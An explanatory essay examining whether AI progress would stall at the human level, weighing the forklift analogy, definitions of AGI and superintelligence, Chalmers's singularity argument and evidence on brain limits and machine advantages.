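# Whether AI Progress Would Pause at the Human Level, and the Forklift Argument

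## What it would mean for AI progress to pause at the human level

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do work for which people need to think, such as proving theorems, writing software or diagnosing an illness. For most of the field's history, machines fell well short of human performance, which served as the target. They have now reached it on many tasks and far surpassed it on some. Progress might stop, slow down, continue at the same pace or speed up around the human level. According to one popular argument, reaching that level would not by itself halt AI progress, just as forklifts did not stop at the strength of the strongest person.

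Both "human level" and "pause" need pinning down before anyone can test that argument.

### Whose level?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. It defines "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. Its example of a large group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole specialised research field or a big corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. An ASI would reliably outperform them, and in perhaps a tenth of the time.

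The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010. Without this restriction, the human level would rise as people's tools improved, and a group of experts could in principle build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

The median person can do far less than a whole field can in ten years. A system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks, but did not exceed them, would fall somewhere in between. Genewein and colleagues allow that it would arguably already count as a kind of superintelligence, and they don't divide the range any further. The meaning of a pause at the human level therefore depends on which humans AI is compared with. Machines that stalled at the level of the best expert would be well beyond AGI, while machines that stalled at the level of the median person would never replace a good engineer.

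Other researchers do divide the human range into levels. The higher levels of the "Levels of AGI" scale, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, start at the 50th percentile of skilled adults ("Competent"), followed by the 90th ("Expert"), the 99th ("Virtuoso") and performance above every human ("Superhuman"), according to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the Competent level, although the median skilled adult and the median adult differ in ability on any task that needs training. Researchers can also label the same system differently. AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind described in 2016, is a Virtuoso on the Levels scale, but Genewein and colleagues call it superhuman.

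A percentile also depends on the people sampled. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They split cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would record the share of the sample that a system outperforms on each. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. They would still want further scrutiny of the second system, because a practical sample is unlikely to capture everything people can do. They also insist that the people and the AI systems have the same tools, since a test of historical knowledge no longer measures memory if one side can search the web.

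Other definitions of AGI use different human baselines. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists a weak sense of AGI at the average human level, a partial sense at expert level, and a full sense that covers roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. The term has been loose from the start. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain", which includes both parity and everything above it.

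How many tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) places a system that can operate across the majority of human cognitive task domains one level below a system that can do the entire suite. "The human level" is therefore ambiguous until we specify which people and which tasks we mean. On a single task, the human range runs from an ordinary person's performance to that of the best person. Machines can reach the bottom of that range long before they pass the top, if they ever do.

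### Uneven abilities

The same AI system can be far above people at one task and below them at another, which researchers call a jagged profile. The image comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts that AI help substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Because of this unevenness, these definitions don't give a simple sequence of dates, with machines matching the median person in one year and the expert in a later one, as they would if machines improved at everything together.

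Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measured the unevenness of models' abilities. They take a model's score on a test, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, so zero is the average person and +2 is near the top. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find manageable, people averaged 64.2% and the same model scored 41%, or 1.02 standard deviations below. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, improved a little in mathematics, to 2.29 standard deviations above the human average, and a lot on the puzzles, to 0.47 above.

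Both models date from 2025, and the researchers offer the two tests only as an illustration of their method, but the example shows how AI can reach parity with humans at different times on different tasks. One system was near the top of the human distribution in mathematics while it was in roughly the bottom sixth on the puzzles. The mathematics average comes from an expert group, so the two tests use different human levels. The gaps are much longer across separate systems. AlphaGo was playing at the top of the human range nine years before Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of the average person on visual puzzles.

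An average can hide a jagged profile of abilities. Suppose the human level is 100 on each of four tasks, and a system scores 160, 120, 80 and 40. Its average is exactly human, but it is at the human level on none of the tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest treating AGI as a floor, the general level below which a system's abilities do not drop, with some abilities well above it. The first AGI in this sense will already be superhuman at many things, as Genewein and colleagues also expect. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a paper on firms that employ both people and machines, defines an AI as "minimal AGI" if some mixture of people would have the same average abilities, and as superintelligent if it beats every such mixture. These definitions leave out a system with one enormous strength and one ordinary weakness.

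Morris and colleagues expect the jaggedness to last, but they concede that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it still lacked. While the jaggedness lasts, "reaching the human level" refers to a period of years during which AI reaches human level at some tasks earlier than at others.

### Five courses after parity

Suppose, for simplicity, that a single score measured general ability, that the median person scored 100, and that AI systems had been gaining 10 points a year and reached 100 in year 0. The table shows five ways their score might change after that. The numbers are invented.

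| Course | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent limit at 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plateau of six years, then the old pace | 100 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Slowdown to 3 points a year | 100 | 103 | 115 | 130 |
| No change of pace | 100 | 110 | 150 | 200 |
| Acceleration, each yearly gain 2 points larger than the last | 100 | 112 | 180 | 310 |

A permanent limit means that no later system does appreciably better, however long people keep trying. A limit at the human level need not be exactly 100, since a ceiling of 104 would be the same for every practical purpose. A ceiling of 400 would also be a permanent limit, but it would not stop progress at the human level. A plateau is a period of years in which ability hardly improves before it starts improving again. The first two rows are identical up to year 6, so an observer who saw a flat line in year 5 could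 not tell from the line alone which of the two she was seeing.

In a slowdown, the score keeps rising, but more slowly. People tend to consider this milder than a plateau, and for the first years it is, but by year 10 in the table the score is higher in the plateau scenario (140) than in the slowdown (130). How long a plateau lasts matters as much as whether one happens. Genewein and colleagues also distinguish between halting and slowing when they list possible obstacles on the way from AGI to ASI. Each obstacle could halt progress for a number of years or more, or only slow it, and they treat which it would do as an open research question in each case.

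Acceleration can also take several shapes, and the acceleration row in the table shows a gentle one. With exponential growth, the score would multiply by the same factor every year, while with hyperbolic growth that factor would rise as the score rose. In theory, hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in finite time. In finite physical systems, some limit normally slows growth long before that, and the curve flattens into an S.

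### Whether and when

The phrase "pause at the human level" blurs the question of whether a machine could ever score 150 with the question of whether machines will do so within five years of scoring 100. Of the five courses, only the permanent limit rules out ever reaching 150. Higher ability is possible in the other four, but their scores in year 5 are 100, 115, 150 and 180. An argument that higher ability is possible, however good, therefore rules out none of these four.

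AIXI, a mathematically defined agent discussed by Genewein and colleagues, illustrates the difference. It achieves the highest possible average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more, so it marks the top of intelligence measured that way. But it is incomputable, so no one can build it, and practical methods for approaching it at scale remain elusive. Knowing the upper limit therefore helps an engineer very little in predicting next year's progress.

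Conversely, even a decade-long stall in progress would be weak evidence about whether more is possible, because a temporary plateau would explain it as well as a limit would.

### How current systems learn, and what could stop them

Whether a stall would have anything to do with the human level depends on its cause, and the likely causes lie in how developers build these systems. Most of today's leading systems start with a large language model, a neural network with a very large number of adjustable parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and predicts each next piece. After every prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The network picks up much of what people know and many of their ways of reasoning because these help it predict the text.

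In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the system attempts a task, such as a programming problem, and receives a reward based on the result. Training then makes the behaviour that earned the reward more likely. The system does not need a human solution to copy, but someone or something must be able to score the attempt. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, and then more.

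The third idea is effective compute, a measure of input that multiplies computing power by the gains from more efficient algorithms. A method that needs half the computation for the same result is as good as twice the hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute from three factors. Each year, computing power per dollar is multiplied by about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 as a conservative figure with wide uncertainty. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

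None of this determines how fast ability grows. If every tenfold increase in effective compute added 10 points to the imaginary score, and effective compute grew tenfold each year, the score would rise steadily, as in the fourth row of the table. If ability instead rose in proportion to effective compute, the score would grow tenfold each year. Genewein and colleagues think both are possible, as is anything in between.

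Suppose the score does stall at 100. This might happen because machines have reached parity with people. For instance, text written by people might contain no more ability than its writers had, or human examiners might be unable to score work better than their own. Or the cause might only coincide with parity. If investors stopped paying for ever larger computing centres in the year the score reached 100, progress would slow, but it would have slowed just as much at 60 or 140.

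The jagged profile offers a rough way to tell these causes apart. If progress stops because AI has reached parity, it should stall on each task near the human level for that task, perhaps early for mathematics and late for visual puzzles. If it stops because the money runs out, the four tasks from the earlier example should all stall in the same year, at 160, 120, 80 and 40.

The test can fail. Governments or companies might halt AI development because machines had caught up with people, which would stop progress on every task at once. Human parity in AI research could also change the pace of progress on every other task, since they all depend on that research.

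## The forklift argument, premise by premise

People who expect AI to carry on past the human level often point to forklifts. The strongest person alive can lift only so much, a forklift lifts several times as much, and nobody thinks this needs a special explanation. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Biology set the limits of human strength.
2. Machines that work on other principles passed those limits without pausing at them.
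3. Biology also set the limits of human thinking.
4. So machine thinking need not pause at the human level.

The argument concludes that nothing about human parity itself would make AI progress stop there (the no-stopping claim). A stall at that level for an unrelated reason, such as a loss of funding, would not refute this claim. Because the argument relies on an analogy, it can fail even if all its premises are true, since thinking might differ from lifting in the respect that let machines surpass human strength.

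The argument circulates in many versions, and nobody seems to have a special claim to it. *Human-Level Is Not the Limit*, an article on AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles about the dangers of advanced AI, makes a similar argument. It says that people have built "bulldozers that are much stronger, airplanes that are much faster", as well as skyscrapers and bridges, and that machines can likewise eventually become much better than people at general problem-solving. A blog post titled *Why Artificial Superintelligence Is Inevitable* gives the examples of cars, cranes and skyscrapers, and argues that nothing inherent limited these machines to human abilities once the first one worked. The most general version comes from a commenter on *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that argues against building superintelligence. The commenter writes that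 when people build specialised machines for some kind of work, the machines are almost always better than the direct power of an individual. On this view, people who doubt that AI will pass us are wrong to picture skilled humans near the top of the possible range.

### The strength case in figures

Machines have passed human strength. The record deadlift, in which the lifter raises a barbell from the floor to the hips, is a little over 500 kilograms. An ordinary warehouse forklift can lift two or three tonnes, about five times as much, and can do so all day. One of the world's largest cranes, at a shipyard in Yantai, China, has lifted about 20,000 tonnes, roughly 40,000 times the record deadlift.

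It is harder to say whether machines passed the human level of strength "without pausing," because they never really climbed through the human range. Oxen and waterwheels were stronger than any person long before the steam engine, so engine builders started above the human level and didn't have to work up from the strength of an average man to that of a champion. AI, by contrast, has been climbing through the human range from below, task by task. The history of lifting is good evidence that the limits of muscle don't apply to motors, but it includes hardly any cases that show whether a technology pauses when it reaches the human level.

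Machines also beat people by very different margins in different physical abilities. *Why Artificial Superintelligence Is Inevitable* says that cars surpass human speed "by several orders of magnitude", which is wrong. Even the jet-powered car that broke the sound barrier in 1997 was less than thirty times as fast as the fastest sprinter, and a family car on a motorway is about three times as fast. A crane needs roughly twice the force to lift twice the load, but a car needs about eight times the power to go twice as fast against air resistance, so ten times the power makes it only about 2.2 times as fast. The forklift analogy doesn't establish whether thinking is more like lifting or road speed. If it is like lifting, machines might outperform people by a factor of thousands, whereas if it is like road speed, they would still pass people, but each further gain would require far more resources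 than the last.

### Barak's forklift

In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak used the same image to make a different point in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. Olga Liashchuk, a strongwoman, can walk 24 metres with a 300-kilogram yoke in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. He argues that if we measure strength by what someone can get done, it belongs to the system of driver and machine. People can also combine the strength of several systems, or divide it among different jobs.

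Barak asks whether great ability has to come with goals of its own. The two grew together in human evolution, and it used to be hard to imagine something more intelligent than a person that wanted nothing. GPT models, the language models behind ChatGPT, made this easier to imagine. The vast majority of the computing power used in training went into teaching them to continue a sequence of text, and a great many problems can be put in that form. Barak sees the result as a general problem-solver whose ability is available to whoever uses it, whether a person or another AI. In his view, a suitable prompt can also make the model itself act like an agent. He expects this to favour a world of many competing agents with similar tools over one with a single dominant actor, though he adds that a world of many agents might not be safer.

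None of this supports the no-stopping claim. Barak more or less takes that claim for granted when he writes that models are arguably becoming "arbitrarily intelligent" as they get better at continuing text. He also makes the claim harder to state by counting the driver and the forklift as one system, because every better forklift then raises the human level too, and machines never pass it. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their imaginary human experts only the technology of 2010. The forklift argument has to compare the machine alone with the person alone.

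Barak's picture is also less accurate than it was in 2023. It depends on how computing power is used, and much of that power now goes into later training that rewards systems for completing tasks. Systems trained this way are less like a forklift waiting for a driver.

### Whether thinking has a scale

We can compare a champion weightlifter and a crane because both lift kilograms, but it isn't obvious that thinking has any such unit. The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised this objection in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. He argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of cognition, each with its own scale, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If there were a single scale, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and they can't. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no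 person could do, but it does poorly at other kinds of thinking. Kelly expects AI to produce a variety of unfamiliar minds, each better than ours in some respects, rather than minds that rank above ours on a single scale.

The blogger Scott Alexander answers this kind of objection in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He points out that strength is also a bundle, including grip, biceps and wrestling, and that there may be no fact about whether Mike Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. But Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, and the word is useful because the parts of the bundle are correlated enough. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands, and of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. By this standard, intelligence is about as respectable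 a concept as strength, and we can rank Einstein above a toddler even though we can't rank him against Beethoven.

That works for people, whose different strengths go together because one body supplies them all. A machine can have one strength without another. A forklift can lift heavy loads but can't grip, while a bench vice can grip but can't lift. The question for AI is whether a system's abilities are tied together, as in a person, or separate, as in these machines.

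Alexander thinks different AI abilities are tied together, since larger networks with more training data have tended to improve at many things at once, and GPT-4 beat GPT-2 at both halves of the SAT. In the discussion around *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply to his essay, one side wants to break up the concept of intelligence because AI models consist of several distinct functions. The other suspects that the amount of computation plays the part in AI that general intelligence plays in people. Morris and colleagues' comparison of two Google models gives some support to each view. The newer model was better at both mathematics and visual puzzles, but its gain on the puzzles was five times as large.

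A more ambitious reply to Kelly dates from 2007, when the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single number for the intelligence of any agent, human or otherwise. (Both later worked on *From AGI to ASI* with Genewein.) They consider every task that a computer program could describe. In each task the agent acts, observes what happens and collects rewards, and *V* is the total reward it can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Then:

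intelligence of an agent = the sum, over all tasks, of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

The factor 2^(−*K*) gives simple tasks more weight. A task that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. On this scale, "smarter than a person" has a definite meaning, and neither definition nor convention puts people near the top. The incomputable agent AIXI has the highest score.

The price is in the weights. Suppose there were only three tasks, with descriptions of 2, 4 and 8 bits, and two agents with invented scores:

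| | Task A (2 bits, weight 1/4) | Task B (4 bits, weight 1/16) | Task C (8 bits, weight 1/256) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.258 |
| Person | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.185 |

The machine gets the higher intelligence score, although the person is better at two of the three tasks. The length of a description also depends on the programming language. In a language that needed 4 bits for task A and 2 for task B, the person would score 0.260 and the machine 0.183, although neither had changed. No one can compute the real measure, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Hutter showed that a single scale for all minds can be coherent, but anyone who rejects their weights can reject their ranking. The ranking may also have little to do with tasks that people care about.

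Rankings would differ under other definitions of intelligence. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, a newsletter essay from September 2026, criticises podcast guests for predicting what superintelligence will do before defining intelligence. It points to François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On his definition, a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence, because heavy training can hide a poor ability to generalise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used "intelligence" to mean something closer to skill at finding means to an end.

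Kelly's objection seriously weakens the unqualified claim that machines will be "smarter than us". It does much less to weaken the claim that AI progress won't stop at the human level, because we can make that claim about one task at a time. Nothing about the best human performance at proving theorems or designing chips would make machines stop there. Kelly agrees that machines already exceed people on some dimensions and will exceed them on many more.

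### One machine for everything

Kelly denies that any single machine will do everything better than we do, and he uses the forklift argument's own comparison with physical machines to argue the opposite. Two hundred years after the Industrial Revolution, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task that person does. A forklift can lift two tonnes of bricks but can't lay them, and people remained better at handling awkward, soft or unfamiliar objects long after machines had surpassed them in strength. Engineers have to trade one quality against another, and Kelly thinks the same is true of minds, so a mind built for every purpose would be worse at each than a mind specialised for it.

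If we take the forklift analogy seriously, it suggests that machines will surpass people unevenly, at one task after another. It gives no reason to expect a single system that surpasses them at virtually all tasks, as an ASI would.

However, today's AI systems are already much more general than forklifts. One model can write software, solve competition problems and summarise a contract without being designed separately for each task. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a July 2026 essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes AI's abilities as "spiky in different ways than ours" but finds that the remaining human advantages in mental tasks tend to disappear almost as soon as people identify them. It contrasts these tasks with physical work. Few people expected AI to threaten mathematicians' jobs before truck drivers', and employment in long-distance trucking is slightly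 higher than it was a decade ago. Employment is a poor measure of what machines can do, since law, insurance and cost also affect who drives, but the trucking figure fits the pattern of AI advancing faster in mental work than in physical work. Genewein and colleagues leave progress in general robotics out of their forecasts.

It's also unclear how much it matters whether one machine can do everything. A warehouse with forklifts, conveyor belts and cranes outlifts any team of porters, even though no single machine does all the work. Software is even easier to combine, since one program can pass each job to whichever specialised system does it best. Kelly's trade-offs would then limit each component without preventing the collection from passing the human level. But the collection would have no component that could do the tasks for which no one had thought to build a specialist.

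### Learning from the people to be passed

Forklift designers used engines and hydraulic cylinders instead of filming weightlifters and training a machine to copy them. The strength of the human arm played no part in the design. Kelly makes the same point about aircraft, which fly with propellers and fixed wings, a way of flying that doesn't exist in biology.

The most serious gap in the analogy is that large language models, unlike forklifts, are pretrained largely to predict what people wrote. A lifting robot with powerful motors, trained only to reproduce the movements of champions, including the moment at which they fail, might well stop at the champions' level because of its training rather than its motors. The premise that machines work "on other principles" is plainly true of the hardware that runs an AI system but only partly true of how the system learns. Reinforcement learning weakens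 the tie to human examples because it rewards results. Whether it weakens the tie enough for AI to pass the human level depends on the training methods, and forklifts provide no evidence about that.

To support the premise that biology limits human thinking, AISafety.info cites facts such as that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and that evolution cannot plan ahead. Hardly anyone denies that biology imposes some limit. For the analogy to work, though, that limit also has to be well below the limit on thinking machines, as the limit on muscle is well below the limit on steel. We know this about lifting because cranes exist, but whether it is true of thinking in general is the point in dispute. Kelly asks what evidence we have that the limit isn't us. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes more bluntly of superintelligent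 machines, "We don't even know if they're possible."

### The missing dates

Even a perfect analogy would not show how soon AI would surpass people. Near its start, the AISafety.info article says that machines can "eventually" become much more capable than people, which is all that its comparisons with bulldozers and evolution could support. By the end, it says that superintelligence could come "a short time after AI reaches human level". The article lists many advantages that a digital mind could have, but none of them implies a particular number of years.

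Commenters on *The Problem* argued over this step, though both sides accepted that machines would eventually pass people. The essay had claimed that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. One critic replied that this had so far been false of Go, chess, mathematics, essays and code, unless "very soon" meant typically within ten years and often within a few. A defender conceded the exaggeration and proposed "a handful of years" instead. The critic thought the difference mattered. If systems at about the human level existed for three years before wildly superhuman ones did, people could spend those years studying them and putting them to work, which the critic judged would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

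Someone can therefore accept the forklift argument in full and still expect a long wait. Newport believes that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away", and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. Even if this forecast about current methods is right, it is compatible with the no-stopping claim.

An analogy chosen because it fits a conclusion can illustrate that conclusion, but it adds little evidence for it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who in surveys has usually put human-level AI much further off than anyone else, admits in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy that works. His analogy supports a distant date. The same caution applies to the forklift analogy, which is popular with people who expect human-level AI soon.

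### Chalmers's argument without the analogy

The philosopher David Chalmers reaches a stronger conclusion with no forklifts at all. In *The Singularity* (2010), he distinguishes three grades of machine. "AI" in his sense is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

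1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

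Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. But in 2010 he thought no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

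Only the extension premise bears on a pause at parity, since it covers the whole range from the average person to beyond the best. It depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since beyond a certain point improving the simulation only makes it more faithful. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because almost every program so far has had room for improvement, and engineers can refine a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers adds that if the first human-level AI came from emulation, fast emulated brains would help to find an extendible method.

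This gives a reason why machines passed people, which the forklift argument lacks. Hydraulic lifting is an extendible method because a wider cylinder at the same pressure lifts more, both below and above 500 kilograms. For AI, we therefore need to check whether its methods are still easy to improve at the human level. Current systems don't fit neatly into Chalmers's categories. They come from machine learning, which he counts as extendible, but to the extent that pretraining imitates people, it partly resembles emulation. A method can also be easy to improve up to some point and hard to improve after it. Chalmers allows that human intelligence might be the limit of what is possible, or a local peak from which no easy path leads upwards, or that we might be able to create intelligence only up to our own level. He finds none of these very plausible, though he offers no proof against them.

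Amplification rests on an idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. The idea depends on an unstated assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, and machines would level off just above the best person. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but suspects that a 10% gain in ability would more often lead to a larger gain in the next generation.

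He also answers people who, like Kelly, reject a single scale of intelligence. The argument needs only one ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, and programming is a candidate. Other abilities we care about must then rise with it, at least loosely. Scientific skill might well do so, but wisdom or happiness might not. This version is more modest than the original and fits a jagged profile better, because it leaves open which abilities would rise.

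Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle on the path is a lack of motivation or active prevention. Prinz (2013), a philosopher who finds Chalmers's reasoning problematic, thinks the most serious problem is that human life may end long before any such machines exist. Chalmers already allows for this by including catastrophe among his defeaters. A catastrophe would prevent superintelligence, but it would not be evidence of a limit at the human level.

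Unlike the forklift argument, Chalmers's argument gives a mechanism, a list of ways it could fail and a rough timescale. The timescale is the weakest part. For the step from AI to AI+, it is based mainly on how soon computer products become obsolete, so it is itself an extrapolation from other technology. AI Impacts (2022), a research group's numbered argument, leaves timing out of this step and concludes only that superhuman AI is very likely physically possible, which is easier to defend but less informative. Its reasons are that humans exist, that there is little reason to think no system could do substantially better, and that there are several moderately strong reasons to think more capable systems are possible.

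### The absence of known blockers

AI developers also make the no-stopping claim about their own methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Its first background assumption is headed "No human ceiling". Shah, Irpan and colleagues see no fundamental blockers that would limit systems to human-level abilities under the current way of building AI, broadly interpreted, so they treat greater abilities as a serious possibility to prepare for.

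A footnote raises the possibility that even if AI only automated existing human abilities, running them at much larger scale and speed could produce results different in kind from anything people accomplish. Falling costs make that scale plausible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten, if the trend held. However, adding copies doesn't necessarily improve thinking the way adding forklifts increases the load that can be lifted. Ten people who can't follow a proof individually may not be able to follow it together.

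AI can also work directly with kinds of data that people don't grasp naturally. Shah and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and credit it with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. AlphaFold is better evidence than a crane because it is a learning system and its task is cognitive. But it is evidence about only one narrow ability, for which laboratory measurements supplied the right answers.

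Shah and colleagues say they see no blocker, which doesn't show that none exists, and they present the claim as an assumption for planning. They plan on it because people find it hard to supervise a system more capable than themselves, and harder as the gap grows, so Shah and colleagues want methods that use AI to help with the supervision. A serious possibility is enough to justify this planning, but a forecaster who wanted to know whether AI will be far beyond the human level by a certain year would need much more.

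They also separate the assumption that AI has no ceiling at the human level from their assumptions about timing and pace, which the bulldozer version does not. They are highly uncertain about dates, but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They also assume that automated research could possibly speed up progress, and that ability will grow without large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Someone could reject any of these and still assume there is no ceiling. The plan concentrates on systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future work. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues at the same company still treated it as an open question whether AI progress would soon plateau near the human level.

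## Whether the best human minds mark a limit

No machine yet outperforms people at thinking in general the way cranes outperform them at lifting. Anyone who believes that the best human minds are far from the limit therefore has to argue from what we know about brains, computers and how much human ability varies. The dispute is over headroom, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance.

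### What held the brain back

Evolution built the human brain under constraints that engineers don't share. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about superintelligent machines, lists several. The birth canal limited the size of the skull, while a computer can fill a building. The brain also had to run on the energy its owner could get from food. It uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what a resting body uses. A large computing centre draws more than 100 megawatts, enough to power five million brains.

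Nerve signals are slow too. The chapter puts their top speed at 75 metres a second, so a signal needs about two thousandths of a second to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light travels 600 kilometres in that time, so two halves of a machine could sit in different countries and exchange signals about as quickly as the two sides of a brain. Neurons also fire slowly, so the brain can't rapidly perform any calculation that needs more than about a hundred sequential steps. It has to do many operations in parallel.

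Evolution also cannot start from scratch. It modifies existing animals, and every intermediate form has to survive. In a giraffe, the nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the whole neck, loops round an artery near the heart and runs back up, a detour of several metres that an engineer would remove.

These constraints make it unlikely that the brain is the best thinking device physics allows, but they are much weaker evidence of how far thinking would improve without them. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours, yet elephants are worse at abstract reasoning. The energy figures also partly favour the brain, which does many things on 20 watts that machines need far more power to do.

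The physicist David Deutsch gives another reason to expect headroom, though he draws a very different conclusion himself. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) points out that early humans could think yet invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. He argues that nobody in a typical generation gained anything from innovation, so evolution can hardly have favoured it, and that evolution instead favoured the faithful copying of cultural knowledge. If he is right, selection never acted on the brain for science or mathematics, and it would be surprising if the brain had come close to the best possible performance in either.

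### Faster, more numerous or better

Machines also have advantages of their own, and Genewein and colleagues list six that grow with computing power. Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system can surpass people. It can think faster, combine many smaller minds that work together, or think better. Sotala uses this distinction in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* to sort kinds of superintelligence, and the last column below applies it to the six advantages.

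| Advantage | What it consists of | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A language model can take in several books in seconds | Faster |
| Processing speed | More reasoning steps in the same time, or more lines of reasoning at once | Faster, and sometimes better |
| Memory | Far more material held in mind at once, and far more memorised | Better |
| Independence from hardware | The system can move to another computer, perhaps while running | Neither by itself |
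| Exact copying | A copy includes everything the original has learned | More numerous |
| Shared experience | Copies can pool what each of them has learned | Better |

The clearest gain in quality is in memory. A person can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, and will easily miss a contradiction between page 3 and page 900 of a specification. An AI system that has both pages in its working memory may catch it.

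Shared experience can do as much. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 30 years sees about 130,000. If a thousand copies of a medical system worked at the same pace and pooled what they learned, each would have a career's worth of cases to draw on within a week. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to decide, because a recording leaves out what would have happened if that person had chosen differently.

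Whether speed improves quality depends on the task. Chess engines play better with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues stress that brute-force search fails even in chess unless the program has good judgement about which lines to examine. Extra thinking also helps people make forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, a contest in predicting world events, the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Much of their success came from breaking each question into parts and researching the parts separately, which is slow. Sotala suggests that an AI could research all the parts at once and combine the results.

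Copying an AI does not make it more intelligent, but it lets an organisation fill every post with its best worker, which no human employer can do. The advantage is smaller if the copies are too alike, because they will all overlook the same things.

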